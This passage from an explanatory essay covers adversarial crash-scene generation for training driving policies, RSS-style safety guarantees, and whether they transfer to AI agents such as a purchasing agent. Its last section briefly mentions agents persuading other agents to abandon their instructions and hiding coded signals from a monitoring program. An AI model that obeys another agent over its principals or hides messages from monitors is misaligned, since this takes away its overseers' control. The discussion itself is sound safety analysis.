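The scenes also served as training material. One of the simple policies initially crashed in 85% of a set of critical scenes on unfamiliar routes. It crashed in 7% after training on ScenePilot's scenes and 13% after training on ChatScene's. ScenePilot's lead comes entirely from lane changes and left turns. Across the other six types of scene, the policy crashed in about 6% after training on ScenePilot's scenes and about 2% after training on ChatScene's.

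A collision can be physically avoidable and still be too hard for any careful person to avoid. Xiao and colleagues, whose simulated collisions appeared earlier in the comparison of RSS with the fuzzy safety model, judge the tested car against a model of a careful driver instead of against what is physically possible. They replay the opponent's movements exactly and put the model driver in the tested car's place. The collision counts against the tested car only if the model driver avoids it.

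The fuzzy safety model avoided 88.7% of the new method's collisions, but only 7%, 21% and 45% of those produced by three other methods. Most of the crashes found by those three methods are therefore poor evidence of whether the tested car drove badly. For most of the new method's collisions, the choice of model driver doesn't change the result. RSS, the fuzzy model and a Japanese model of a careful driver all avoid the same 74%, and only 2% are avoided by none of them.

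A weakness of the replay is that the opponent can't respond to what the model driver does differently. A real driver who saw the car ahead brake early might brake too, or swerve. The method also uses only one attacking vehicle at a time, and it doesn't yet cover pedestrians or cyclists, who would need their own movement limits and responsibility rules.

Every check of this kind also depends on when the replacement driver takes over. In the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's modeled human driver still hit the girl. A filter that let the replacement driver take over at 17 mph, just as she appeared, would discard the case as unavoidable. If the replacement driver took over several seconds earlier and could choose a lower speed beside the queue of cars, the case would count as avoidable. Developers who filter training scenes using the later takeover would remove those that could teach a car to slow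 down in advance.

### Measurements in normal traffic

If unavoidable attacks make a policy too timid, it should drive too cautiously even when nobody is attacking it. To measure this, Mei and colleagues trained policies in several ways on 382 recorded traffic scenes, then tested them on 98 others, with and without attacks.

| Training | Crashes in normal traffic | Route completed in normal traffic | Crashes under attack |
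|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% |
| Unrestricted opponent | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Restricted opponent | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Restricted opponent and targeted practice | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% |

The restricted opponent gave slightly better results than the unrestricted one, but the difference in normal traffic was only about one crash across 98 scenes, less than the variation between training runs. The restriction had a clearer effect on learning speed, since the policy reached a crash rate below 16% in 27% fewer training steps.

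The policy trained against the unrestricted opponent, if anything, crashed less and got further than the one trained on recorded traffic alone. That is evidence against the strongest version of the worry about excessive caution, but the opponent was fairly mild. About 96% of the attacks it could choose from were solvable by the expert's standard, though it may have used unsolvable ones more than 4% of the time because it picked the attack most likely to cause a collision. An opponent that mostly made unavoidable attacks might do much more damage.

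Targeted practice, the last row of the table, reduced crashes in normal traffic by more than the restriction did (3.0 percentage points against 1.2). The restriction was slightly better at improving route completion and reducing crashes under attack. In targeted practice, a separate program predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, and training favors the harder ones. A scene with a predicted success rate of 20% comes up eight times as often as one with 90%. Targeted practice probably needs a restricted opponent, because an unsolvable scene has a success rate of zero and would come up most often.

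An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers suggests more strongly that training against unrestricted opponents makes a policy timid. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested two policies in replays of normal traffic. The one trained with the paper's adjustable opponent drove 29% faster on average than the one trained with CAT, the unrestricted opponent in the table above. It also completed 77% of its route instead of 67%, with about the same number of collisions. But the training programs differed in other ways besides how unreasonable the attacks were, so the restriction may not explain the gap. CAT's results also vary considerably between experiments. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with it completed 76% of its route.

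All of these numbers come from driving policies that are too unsafe for the road. Even the best policy crashed in more than one in ten normal scenes. Neither comparison included a count of needless stops or a test of whether a driver behind could have coped with them. It is still unknown whether restricting the opponent makes a competent driving system less hesitant.

### The case for RSS as a model for AI safety

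Some advocates of provably safe AI, who want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, have used RSS to answer critics who think such guarantees can't hold in the physical world. They propose to build the guarantee in layers. Engineers can already prove that the core of an operating system is free of certain faults, and they can estimate how often sensors fail. In the top layer, much as in the design Hasuo recommends, a simple program blocks any action by the learned planner that would break the RSS rules. If the sensors and brakes work as assumed, and other people keep within their limits, such a car will not cause an accident.

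This claim is a narrow one about driving, and its defenders don't extend it to AI systems in general. In the Munich experiments, simple safety software kept a BMW from hitting anything even when the planner was deliberately malicious, which supports the part of the claim about the blocking program.

Critics object that a proof covers only what is in the model, and cars will keep meeting things that aren't, such as new kinds of scooters, or deer and toddlers ignoring traffic rules. A car's perception system would have to recognize when it is looking at something new, and no known method can guarantee that. On this view, nobody can prove that a system is safe in an open world. Safety instead takes continuous work after release, such as recording near misses and correcting the design, and it can decline when a company cuts the budget for that work.

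The advocates have largely conceded the general point and now stress that the guarantee depends on its assumptions. That seems right, and it makes much of the dispute a factual question about how often the assumptions fail. The objection still matters for RSS itself. Its safe-distance formula works for any object whose speed and braking limits the car knows, but the car must first recognize that the object beside the road is a child and not a mailbox.

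Another objection is that the cause of harm can be hard to assign. If a car skids on oil that a truck has spilled, the fault could lie with the truck driver, with whoever failed to clean the road, or with the car for going too fast. RSS avoids such questions by defining improper behavior inside a small model. Outside driving, that definition may miss the harm. An AI system that explains how to make a biological weapon hasn't attacked anyone, so a rule against causing harm directly would let it answer. It would also need a rule against helping others cause harm, like the one people have in criminal law.

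The opposite mistake is to require that no harm ever occur around the system. A car could meet that standard only by staying parked, and a powerful AI system could perhaps meet it only by controlling everyone else.

### What other AI agents would need

RSS relies on several features of traffic that drivers take for granted. Nobody seems to have tested systematically which of these features exist between other AI agents, so any answer is partly guesswork. One example of such an agent is one that buys supplies for a company and negotiates with the sellers' agents.

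Physics limits how fast every road user can move, and all the safe distances depend on that. A car 50 meters away, for example, can't arrive in a tenth of a second. Software has no comparable top speed, and a hostile program might send thousands of messages before anyone notices. But the company can set its own limits. If its bank refuses any payment above 500 euros a day, the agent can't spend more than that, whatever the sellers' agents do. Such a guarantee against the full worst case is usually impractical on the road but easy to provide here. Designers of software agents may therefore need fewer assumptions about how others behave than car designers do, at least where a permission or a spending cap limits the damage.

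Drivers also share a traffic code that sets who must yield. Contract law covers some of what the buying agent does, but no rule specifies how hard a seller's agent may bargain, or whether it may try to persuade the buyer's agent to abandon its instructions. Without such a rule, a proper response is hard to define, because nothing establishes what each side may expect of the other.

Even with rules, the buying agent would have to notice violations. An RSS check needs only a few visible quantities, such as a car's position and speed, but the effect of a message depends on what it means and what the recipient does with it. One agent could send another a coded instruction that the monitoring program can't read. The program could block every message it can't read, but a signal hidden in an ordinary sentence might still get through.

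Recorded driving shows roughly how hard people brake, and those habits change slowly. A software agent's behavior can change overnight with an update, so last month's records are a poor guide to its limits. Many agents may also be copies of the same program, so they might all misjudge a gap at the same moment, which human drivers near each other usually don't do.

Liability depends on finding the person responsible. Cars have license plates and their owners usually have insurance, but an agent can act for someone nobody can identify, and then the victim bears the loss. The company could refuse to deal with any agent that has no registered owner, much as a country keeps unregistered cars off its roads.

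A car's fallback maneuver is usually a stop, which works well on a quiet street but badly in a fast lane. The buying agent can often stop more safely, by not signing. If it has to stop after paying but before the seller has confirmed the order, the designers can borrow a method from databases that either completes both steps or undoes both. Sending a trade secret to a competitor can't be undone, so the agent needs to check for trade secrets before it sends anything.
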